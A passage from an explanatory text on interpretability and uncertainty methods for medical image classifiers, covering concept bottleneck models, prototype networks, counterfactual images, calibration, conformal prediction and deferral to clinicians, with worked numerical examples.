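Defenders of heatmaps usually reply that they help developers find faults when they look at many cases, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for this. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the search but was only 82% accurate on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network was using faces and hairstyles, and the researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures the same and trained the network again. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test.

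The heatmaps only raised a suspicion here. The example is persuasive because the researchers then counted the men and women in the training data and changed the balance. If the maps had been misleading, the count would have shown it, and the team would have lost only a few hours. A clinician who follows a misleading map has no such check, and her patient bears the consequences.

Looking at many cases also averages out some of the errors in individual maps. If 60 of 100 false alarms have a hot spot on the metal token in the corner, this is unlikely to be chance. Errors that all the maps share remain, however. A drain has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges will highlight drains even if the network ignores them. A developer can check for this by making the same maps from an untrained copy of the network. If those maps also highlight the drains, the original maps are not evidence that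 the network uses drains as a shortcut.

The experiments therefore support Ghassemi's claim about single cases fairly well, at least for the heatmaps tested so far. Methods disagree, the best of them locate disease less well than radiologists do, and nobody has shown that a map in the right place reliably means that the network used the right sign. The experiments do not measure how much the maps reassure clinicians, which requires experiments on clinicians. The claim that heatmaps help developers has less evidence, mostly examples such as the doctors and nurses, but the maps can be much less reliable and still help, because developers can test what they suggest. If a map highlights a drain, for example, a developer can erase the drain and run the network again.

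## Explanations by concepts, examples and altered images

Even a faithful heatmap shows a radiologist only which area of an image influenced the diagnosis, not which features in that area mattered. Developers have therefore built networks that score named signs before giving a diagnosis, and others that compare each image with stored examples. For a network that does neither, separate software can alter the image until the diagnosis changes, so that a doctor can describe the difference. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, give written reasons. All of these explanations resemble a colleague's reasoning more than a heatmap does, but they can still misrepresent what the network used to reach its diagnosis.

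### Signs first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model scores a list of signs chosen by experts and then works out the diagnosis from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built several for knee X-rays. The task was to grade osteoarthritis, a disease in which a joint wears down, from 0 to 3. The 36,369 images came with radiologists' grades for ten signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. In symbols,

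ĉ = g(x)  and  ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, g is a convolutional network that outputs the ten sign scores ĉ, and f is a much smaller network that turns them into a grade ŷ. The smaller network receives only these ten scores, not the image.

A simplified example, with three signs and invented weights, shows what happens when a radiologist corrects one of them.

| Sign | Weight | Model's score | After correction |
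|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bone spurs | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted grade (weighted sum) | | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The model first gives 1.3, which rounds to grade 1, or mild arthritis. The radiologist recognises that the supposed bone spur is an artefact and sets the bone spur score to 0. The second stage runs again and gives 0.3, which rounds to grade 0. She couldn't do this with CheXNet, because its 1,024 features have no names.

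Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' recorded grades. They measured the model's root mean square error, a typical distance from the correct grade that gives extra weight to large mistakes. Correcting two signs reduced this error from just over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. However, no clinician took part, and every simulated correction was right by the study's own standard, whereas a working radiologist will sometimes overrule a correct score.

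### Hidden information in the sign scores

A sign score can also contain information about something other than that sign, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose two patients both have grade 1 bone spurs, but only one has a narrowed joint. The model gives that patient a bone-spur score of 1.1 and the other patient 0.9. Both scores are accurate, and a screen that rounds them shows 1 for each patient, but the second stage can still use the difference of 0.2 as information about the joint space.

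The amount of leakage depends on how developers train the two stages. With independent training, the second stage learns from the radiologists' grades for the signs. With sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished first stage. With joint training, the two stages learn together by minimising

total loss = loss on the diagnosis + λ × loss on the signs

where λ sets the importance of getting the signs right. The first stage can then adjust its sign scores in any way that helps the diagnosis, as long as they stay fairly close to the radiologists' grades.

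In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the same knee data by building models that each used only one sign. A single sign should predict arthritis much less well than all ten. They compared each model with a predictor that used the radiologists' grades for that sign.

| Source of the sign values | Error with one sign | Error with all ten |
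|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' grades | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Model, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Model, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Model, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

Jointly trained models performed nearly as well with one sign as with ten. If a score labelled "bone spurs" predicts arthritis much better than the radiologists' grades for bone spurs, it must contain other information. The sequential models also did slightly better than the radiologists' grades for nine of the ten signs. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because a score of 1.4 can describe a spur that falls between two grades.

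Because of leakage, the list of signs no longer contains all the reasons for the diagnosis, and correcting a sign can erase useful hidden information along with the mistake. Koh and colleagues saw this in a joint model trained with λ at only 0.01, whose grades became slightly less accurate when they replaced its sign scores with the correct ones.

Researchers can also measure leakage directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this formula for sign i:

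leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis y before anyone looks at the signs. I(cᵢ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the true sign removes, and I(ĉᵢ; y) is how much the model's score removes. If the true sign removes 30% of the uncertainty and the score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.05.

A low leakage value can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on an artificial benchmark, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a leakage of 0.052, and a design that represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number had 0.098. The lowest value, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the answer directly from the image, bypassing its concept scores. Those scores leaked almost nothing because the answer didn't depend on them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based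 Models* (2026) counts such a bypass as a form of leakage. A buyer should therefore also check that changing the concept scores changes the diagnosis.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to convert every score to a yes or no before the second stage. This removes the decimals that carry the hidden information, but it also removes any legitimate detail about a borderline spur. It doesn't help when the score for a sign relies on a shortcut. A model could score "collapsed lung edge" by detecting the drain, and the score would look accurate if most of the test patients had drains.

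### Looking for signs in a finished network

Most networks have no layer of named signs, but developers can search an existing network for something similar. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal numbers that corresponds to a sign. To find the one for bone spurs, a developer collects X-rays with and without spurs, records the numbers that one layer produces for each, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector v points from the group without spurs towards the group with them. The developer then calculates how much the diagnosis score S would rise if the layer's output a moved a little in that direction:

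sensitivity = ∂S/∂a · v

If the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, so a small move towards "bone spurs" raises the score.

The method fails if the network doesn't store the sign in a simple form. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers of this kind on a standard knee network. The classifiers' average error in grading the signs was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. The direction may also combine several signs. Knees with spurs often have narrowed joints too, so a move towards "bone spurs" may partly be a move towards "narrowing". A positive sensitivity, like a suspicious heatmap, is a reason to investigate further.

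### Comparing the image with stored examples

Radiologists judge a breast mass partly by its margin. A smooth, clear edge suggests a benign mass, while thin spikes radiating outwards, called spicules, suggest cancer. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a network that classifies the margin by comparing it with prototypes, which are small patches from training mammograms. The finished network has four prototypes for clear margins, three for indistinct ones and four for spiculated ones. It works in five steps:

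1. Convolutional layers turn the area around the mass into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 512 numbers in each cell.
2. The network calculates the squared distance d between each cell's numbers and each prototype's, and converts it to a similarity.
3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
4. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin.
5. A second weighted sum turns the three margin scores into a probability of cancer.

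The similarity is

s = ln[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 4 gives about 0.2. The last step is short enough to print in full:

m = −16 × clear − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

p = sigmoid((m − 155) / 100)

A mass with invented scores of −10 for clear, −5 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated has m = 160 + 50 + 120 = 330 and a probability of cancer of 0.85.

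A radiologist can see which stored patches raised the score and can also question the weights. In this formula, an indistinct margin lowers the probability of cancer, although radiologists usually regard one as suspicious. This discrepancy would have gone unnoticed in an ordinary network. The weight may result from the small dataset, which had only 516 images of masses with these three types of margin.

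The similarity itself is harder to check, because the 512 numbers in a cell are as obscure as CheXNet's features. Two patches may be close because both contain spicules, or because they have the same brightness, grain or surrounding tissue. A doctor who sees two spiculated patches side by side will naturally assume that the network matched the spicules.

Barnett's team based their first version on an earlier prototype network called ProtoPNet. It classified margins accurately but relied on the wrong parts of the image. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and the team added a penalty for similarity anywhere else. They then measured how much of each prototype's strongest response fell in the right place.

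| | Inside the lesion | On the part of the margin the radiologist marked |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's network | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 51% | 24% |
| Standard network with Grad-CAM | 45% | 21% |

The penalty clearly helped, but more than half of the strongest response still fell outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant. The coarse grid may explain some of this. Even a perfect result would show only that the locations matched, which the training had directly rewarded. It would not prove that the network measured similarity the way the radiologist did.

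### Training networks to use the lesion

Marking lesions is one of several ways to push a network towards medically relevant evidence. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision transformer's summary of a whole breast ultrasound image, which it uses for the diagnosis, with its representation of each small patch. The transformer could classify the images reliably even when the patches most similar to the summary lay outside the lesion. The highest-scoring regions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, tended to overlap the lesion.

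Bai and colleagues pretrained transformers in three ways: by matching altered copies of the same image, by teaching the network to outline lesions, and by pairing images with medical text. They report that all three shifted the transformer's attention towards the lesion and that pairing with text worked best.

However, a patch that resembles the summary need not have influenced it, and a background patch in a transformer may hold information copied from the lesion. Covering the patch and running the network again would be a better test. The benefit of text is also surprising, because the researchers derived each description from the image's diagnostic label. A sentence about malignant masses in general doesn't include the location of this patient's mass, so the text probably didn't help by indicating where the lesion was.

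### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, one of Barnett's co-authors, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An added explanation whose calculation is simpler than the network's will be wrong for some patients, and the doctor won't know which ones. With an interpretable model, the doctor sees the steps that actually produce the output. Rudin also rejects the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate.

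The knee and breast studies both measured the cost in accuracy.

| Task | Interpretable model | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis grade, joint training (error) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Knee arthritis grade, independent training (error) | 0.435 | 0.441 |
| Type of breast mass margin (AUC) | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Breast cancer (AUC) | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The independently trained model is the fairest test for the knees because joint training leaks the most, and it still did as well as the standard network. Koh and colleagues also found that a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the standard network, which offsets some of the work of having experts grade ten signs. But knee arthritis is a favourable case, because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. When given the radiologists' own sign grades, Margeloiu's predictor had an error of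 only 0.16, so the list of signs was nearly complete and most of the full model's error came from reading the signs off the image.

Breast cancer is a harder test because a mass's margin is only part of the evidence. The interpretable model's AUC was three points lower than the standard network's, but with only 75 test images its 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 0.94, so the true difference could be zero or much larger than three points. The radiologists, who had more information than the model, reached 0.91. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the standard network may have inferred the patient's age from the density of her breast tissue. If so, some of its advantage came from age, a real risk factor that a doctor would already know and might count twice.

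Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore holds fairly well where experts can already list the relevant signs. It remains unproven for diagnoses that depend on features nobody has named, where a standard network might add the most.

Her claim about faithfulness is strongest when a model's inputs already have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. With images, a network must first compute the "bone spurs" score or the similarity to a prototype. The final sum accurately describes how the model combined these numbers, but leakage shows that their labels can be wrong. An interpretable design reduces how much of the calculation a hospital has to test, but doesn't remove the need for testing.

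### Changing the image until the diagnosis changes

A counterfactual image is a version of the patient's image altered just enough to change the network's output. If a classifier labels a mole malignant, but labels it benign after software lightens the pigment and removes some brown spots from the surrounding skin, the pigment and the spots probably contributed to the original result. Unlike a heatmap, the original and altered images together can show a change in colour or texture across the whole picture.

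DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five classifiers on melanomas and harmless look-alikes. Two were smartphone apps called Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and another, DeepDerm, was a reproduction of Esteva's network from 2017. The audit had five steps:

1. Train a generator, a network that alters images, for each classifier on each of two image collections.
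2. Make two versions of each image, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs that fail to cross the threshold or that contain obvious artefacts.
4. Show the pairs in random order to two dermatologists, without revealing which version is which, and ask them to name every difference.
5. Count how often each feature differed and in which direction.

Training the generator meant minimising

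total loss = realism loss + target loss + 3 × return loss

The realism loss is high if the altered image doesn't look like a real photograph, and the target loss is high if the classifier's output is far from the intended value. The return loss is high if the generator can't turn the altered image back into the original. This loss discourages unnecessary changes.

The dermatologists compared versions of 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, which are taken with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which nearly always appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness, but they often differed in whether these features made a malignant prediction more or less likely.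 Scanoma misclassified one harmless lesion as a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

DeGrave's team then tested one of these findings without the generator, using a standard formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in the collection. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest change was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score. This is strong evidence that the same mole could get a different result under different lighting. Most of the other features, such as irregular pigment networks, were not tested this way because no formula can add or remove them cleanly.

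### How the generator can mislead

The generator is a second network with its own faults, and it can change several features at once. In the ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference, and it appeared in the malignant version for all five classifiers. The generator may have darkened the patient's skin tone or dimmed the light, and DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell which. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, but a classifier that depends on skin tone needs more varied training images, while one that depends on lighting may need better control of the camera.

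A generator can also make changes that don't affect the classifier's score. The original method trained the generator to make each altered image resemble real images with the same classifier score. If melanoma photographs often contained a ruler, the generator might have added rulers even if they had no effect on the score. DeGrave's team dropped the same-score requirement and required only that the altered image look like a real one.

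Altered images may not reveal everything that influences a network's output. A generator can't show the effect of an object that is rare in its training images, and the dermatologists could name only differences that they could see. Selvaraju's altered photograph of a dog and a cat showed that an invisible change can reverse a network's output. A generator could also make invisible changes that affect the output, and a doctor might then attribute the whole effect to the visible change.

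The counterfactual images can show that hair affects a classifier's output, but finding out why requires counting the images with hair in the training data. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, suggests that a classifier might link hair with melanoma because many melanomas in its training set happened to be on hairy skin. In the dermoscopic images, however, hair usually appeared in the benign version.

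Newer generators use diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, experts judged the altered retinal images realistic. Realism is necessary because an unrealistic image may change the classifier's output just by being strange, but it isn't evidence that the classifier used the altered feature. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes altering slides of bowel cancer to change the predicted status of a genetic marker. Three independent classifiers shifted their predictions in the same direction, so the changes were more than a quirk of one network. However, all three learned from the same collection of slides and could have learned the same shortcut.

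### Reasons written by vision-language models

A vision-language model can produce a sentence such as "the right lung has collapsed, because its edge is visible and no vessel markings lie beyond it". Doctors explain diagnoses to each other this way, but this form of explanation is also the easiest to produce without any connection to the image. The model has learned from text which reasons usually accompany a diagnosis, so it can write a plausible reason for almost any answer.

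MedTech Dive describes a study of GPT-4V, an early version of ChatGPT that could process images and is now several generations old. On multiple-choice questions about medical images, the model did as well as physicians without access to outside resources. But 27% of the time it reached the right answer while making mistakes about what the image contained. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers called the study small, and its figures are weak evidence about current models. Still, the study shows that accuracy on such questions doesn't establish that the model's written reasons are correct.

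The 27% figure also doesn't identify the cause. GPT-4V may have misread the image, or it may have chosen an answer from the patient's history and then described an image to match. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by asking the same questions without the images. If a model gets 80% right with the images and 65% right without them, most of its correct answers don't require the image. If it describes a "visible lung edge" when given no X-ray, it has made up that finding.

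Swapping the image is a stricter test than removing it, because a model may give no answer when the image is missing. A researcher keeps the patient's history, replaces the X-ray of a collapsed lung with one of a healthy lung, and compares the model's descriptions before and after the swap. If the model still describes a collapsed lung, its description came from the history.

A written explanation that changes with the image may still give the wrong reason for the diagnosis. The model might detect a chest drain, infer a pneumothorax and then describe the lung edge because radiologists do. A doctor who checks the X-ray will find the edge where the text places it, so only an edit to the image, such as erasing the drain, would show that the model relied on the drain.

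## Uncertainty estimates and classifiers that decline to answer

The software may be able to signal that a diagnosis is doubtful even when nobody can establish why the network gave it. It can attach a probability, return several possible diagnoses instead of one, or pass the case to a clinician. These signals help only if they appear on the cases the network gets wrong. Researchers can check this by comparing the network's diagnoses with a reference standard.

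### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients it scores at 80% have the disease. Researchers test this by sorting patients into bins by score, as in these invented results for 1,000 X-rays.

| Score range | X-rays | Average score | Share with pneumothorax | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
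| 0–20% | 600 | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| 20–40% | 100 | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| 40–60% | 80 | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| 60–80% | 70 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 80–100% | 150 | 94% | 80% | 14 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) × |average score − share with the disease|

The gap between the network's confidence in its top answer and its accuracy is 6.1 percentage points here. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured the same kind of gap in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and typically found errors of 4% to 10%, mostly from overconfidence. One explanation is that a large network can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

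Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's final sum z by a number T before converting it to a probability:

p = sigmoid(z/T)

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant T, which developers choose using images they kept out of training. With T = 2, a score of 94% becomes 80%. Patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

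Temperature scaling would not work for the network in the table. It leaves a score of 50% unchanged, although only 35% of patients with that score have a pneumothorax, and with T = 2 it raises a score of 5% to 19%. An older method called Platt scaling uses two numbers, a and b, in p = sigmoid(az + b), and can lower all the scores. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.65, every bin comes within about three percentage points of the observed share. A network trained with extra weight on positive images may need this kind of correction.

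A classifier calibrated for one group of patients may be badly calibrated for another. For example, its scores may be accurate in a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease but far too high in one where 1% have it. If sick patients' images look the same in both clinics, and so do healthy patients' images, a score of 80% in the second clinic corresponds to a risk of about 9%. New equipment can cause further errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse on data that differed from the training data.

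A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program that gives everyone a score of 10% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero but doesn't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

### Disagreement between networks

A score of 50% may mean that the image is ambiguous, or that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image. To tell these cases apart, developers can train an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting points, and compare their scores.

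| | Scores from five networks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Patient B | 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.50 |

All the networks give uncertain predictions for patient A's image, so a CT scan may help more than further training would. Their predictions for patient B conflict, and training on more images like patient B's might resolve the conflict.

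Training five networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it uses only one network. It runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of features on each run. The spread of the scores then measures the disagreement between runs.

The extra work may bring little benefit. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites two benchmarks in which such methods did not consistently outperform the confidence of a single network. Networks trained on the same images can also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is falsely reassuring.

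### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single diagnosis with a list that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard version. With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, it has five steps:

1. Collect 99 images with confirmed diagnoses that the network did not see in training.
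2. Give each image a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct diagnosis.
3. Calculate the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of cases, α is the error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
5. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of every possible diagnosis, and return each diagnosis whose result is no larger than the cut-off.

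Suppose the cut-off is 0.82 and the network assigns a skin lesion probabilities of 0.55 for a mole, 0.30 for melanoma and 0.15 for a harmless keratosis. The nonconformity scores are 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85. Only the keratosis score exceeds the cut-off, so the software returns "mole or melanoma". If the probability for a mole had been 0.96, the list would contain only "mole".

The guarantee is

P(the list contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

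The proof assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others. Her nonconformity score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked. In 90 of those places, her score is within the cut-off, so the list includes her true diagnosis.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. With only 99 calibration cases, the actual coverage at one hospital could easily be 85% or 94%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage in real use can fall below the stated level for this reason.

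Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any model, however bad. If the probabilities are random noise, the lists will contain random diagnoses, but enough of them to include the right one 90% of the time. A hospital therefore needs to check both how long the lists are and what they contain. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists with labels that several experts gave each image, and found that the lists reliably included the correct class but often added unlikely ones.

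The method helps least when there are only two possible diagnoses, because a list of both gives the clinician no information. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a classifier could meet a 90% coverage guarantee by returning both diagnoses for 90% of patients and a single wrong one for the other 10%, which would make every definite answer wrong. They therefore object to studies that treat one-item lists as the trustworthy cases. The classifier is often more accurate in these cases, but the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure this.

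### Coverage in groups of patients

Coverage is an average, so, like sensitivity, it can hide a group for whom the method usually fails. If the lists include the correct diagnosis for 95% of 900 common cases but only 45% of 100 unusual ones, overall coverage is still 90%.

In Mehrtens and colleagues' test on a collection of seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above it for ordinary moles and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% coverage overall on 4,900 images from a pneumonia collection, but 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other.

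A developer can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group, if there are enough cases. With eight melanomas and a 10% error rate, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the software has to include melanoma in every list. With nine melanomas, the cut-off would be the highest score, so one odd image could determine it. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with many examples of a rare disease might do better using them for training.

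### Coverage at another hospital

The guarantee depends on new patients resembling the calibration cases, which they often don't at a different hospital. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, trained networks to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. They used photographs from one Indian collection, APTOS, for training and calibration, then tested the networks on 455 photographs from another Indian eye clinic. These are the results for a small convolutional network, with a target of 90%.

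| How the software builds the list | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, other clinic | Severe disease, other clinic | Average grades listed, other clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cut-off | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| Adds grades until their total probability is high enough | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| Same, but adjacent grades only | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |

With the standard cut-off, the list omitted the correct grade for about seven in ten patients with severe disease. The average list had 1.20 grades on APTOS and only 0.19 more at the other clinic, so a doctor there would have had little warning that the share of lists without the correct grade had more than tripled.

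Severe disease made up about 5% of the training photographs and 18% of those from the other clinic. Requiring each list to contain only adjacent grades helped because a list that runs from moderate to proliferative disease has to include severe disease between them. However, these lists were also the longest, and their coverage was still well below 90%. There were only 84 photographs of severe disease, so the 71.0% has a 95% interval from 56.9% to 83.8%.

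A transformer that Hasan and colleagues tested on the French Messidor-2 photographs did no better. Its coverage with the second method fell from 92.0% to 63.2%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) did not consistently rise when coverage fell, so a hospital that monitored only the ECE could have missed the drop in coverage.

Recalibration on local images can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a network on lymph node slides from three clinics and found that its coverage fell below target at two others. Recalculating the cut-off using 1,000 images from the new clinics returned coverage to the target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar result for blood cells. After recalibration on 1,000 outside images, coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2%, against a target of 90%. Someone must first label the images used for recalibration,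 and the restored guarantee again holds only on average across patients.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A chest X-ray network will produce a pneumothorax score for a photograph of a foot, because its final layer outputs a number for any grid of pixels. Developers therefore add a separate check that the image resembles the training data.

The simplest check rejects images on which the network has low confidence, but a network can be confident about an image unlike any in its training data. Another check measures the distance between the new image's internal features, such as CheXNet's 1,024 averages, and those of the most similar training images, and flags the new image if the distance is too large. If a developer sets the threshold at a distance that only 1% of familiar images exceed, the check will wrongly flag about 1% of similar images, but the developer still won't know how many unfamiliar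 images it will catch.

An X-ray of the wrong body part should be easy to detect because it differs in nearly every feature. A new scanner may change every image so slightly that few are flagged, but the average distance over several hundred images would reveal the change. Detecting the change does not show whether it affects accuracy. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which moving a network to another manufacturer's scanner or another protocol lowered the AUC by 0.05 on average. Rejecting every image from the new scanner would discard many correct results, while ignoring the change would allow extra errors.

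A disease absent from the training data is probably the hardest case. Most of the image looks normal, and training favored features that separate the diagnoses in that data. The network may have no feature that responds to the new disease, and could assign the image to the most similar known diagnosis with high confidence.

A single image can't show that a disease has become more or less common. When Mehrtens and colleagues changed the proportions of diagnoses among images from the same clinics, coverage fell below target even though each image was of a familiar kind.

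*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) links the length of the list of possible labels to the network's estimated reliability on each image. In one test on everyday photographs, the researchers estimated reliability from how often the network had been right on the 50 most similar images. Standard lists included the correct label for 90% of images overall, but for a smaller share of the images with the lowest estimated reliability. The new methods included it more often for those images without making lists longer on average. On lymph node slides, the new methods also gave longer lists to images with lower estimated reliability.

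### Deferring to a clinician

The usual deferral rule sends a case to a clinician when the network's confidence is low. This makes sense only if the clinician is more likely than the network to be right about such cases. Google researchers and their collaborators describe a system for testing this, called CoDoC, in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues), whose final version appeared in 2023. CoDoC uses three facts about each past case: the classifier's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It compares the classifier's accuracy with the clinician's at each score.

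| Classifier's score | Classifier correct | Clinician correct | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 99% | 97% | Use the classifier |
| 0.2–0.6 | 70% | 85% | Defer |
| Above 0.6 | 92% | 88% | Use the classifier |

The real system uses smooth curves instead of bands because one dataset had only 26 cancers to learn from. The hospital can choose how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms without changing the classifier.

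Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on stored mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two radiologists, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

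With the setting for specificity, CoDoC did slightly better than two radiologists on both sensitivity and specificity while reducing human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. With the setting for sensitivity, the researchers treated specificity as preserved because they allowed a margin of five points, but a fall of one point means about 250 more false alarms in exchange for about 14 more cancers found.

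After the researchers retuned the deferral rule on local cases, the system also worked at an American centre where the classifier alone did worse than before. Its sensitivity was 6.9 points higher than a single radiologist's, and it required 55% fewer human readings.

On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, deferral with CoDoC improved three of five commercial products but not the two most accurate. Those two barely improved even when the rule learned from the test cases themselves, which should have given it an unfair advantage. For them, the score did not identify cases in which a radiologist would do better.

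All of these workflows were simulated with opinions that clinicians had already recorded. Radiologists might read images differently if they knew that the software sent them only the difficult cases.

A Dutch study published in 2025 used a related rule, in which the classifier decides alone only when it is confident. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram. Healthcare in Europe describes the measure of uncertainty as the entropy of p, the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region:

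H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H of a probability p is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.14 bits when p is 2%. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* describes a study of 41,469 examinations from 15,522 women. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that under the hybrid approach, radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations, with cancer detection and recall rates comparable to those of ordinary double reading. This was again a simulation on stored images, and in RSNA's *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* the lead researcher, Verboom, calls for further research, ideally a prospective trial.

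Deferral rules can also fail at a new site. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* fitted a rule to one set of skin images and applied it unchanged to an outside collection.

| | Original source | Outside collection |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal coverage (target 90%) | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Cases the classifier decided alone | 32.4% | 11.5% |
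| Accuracy on those cases | 97.9% | 93.0% |

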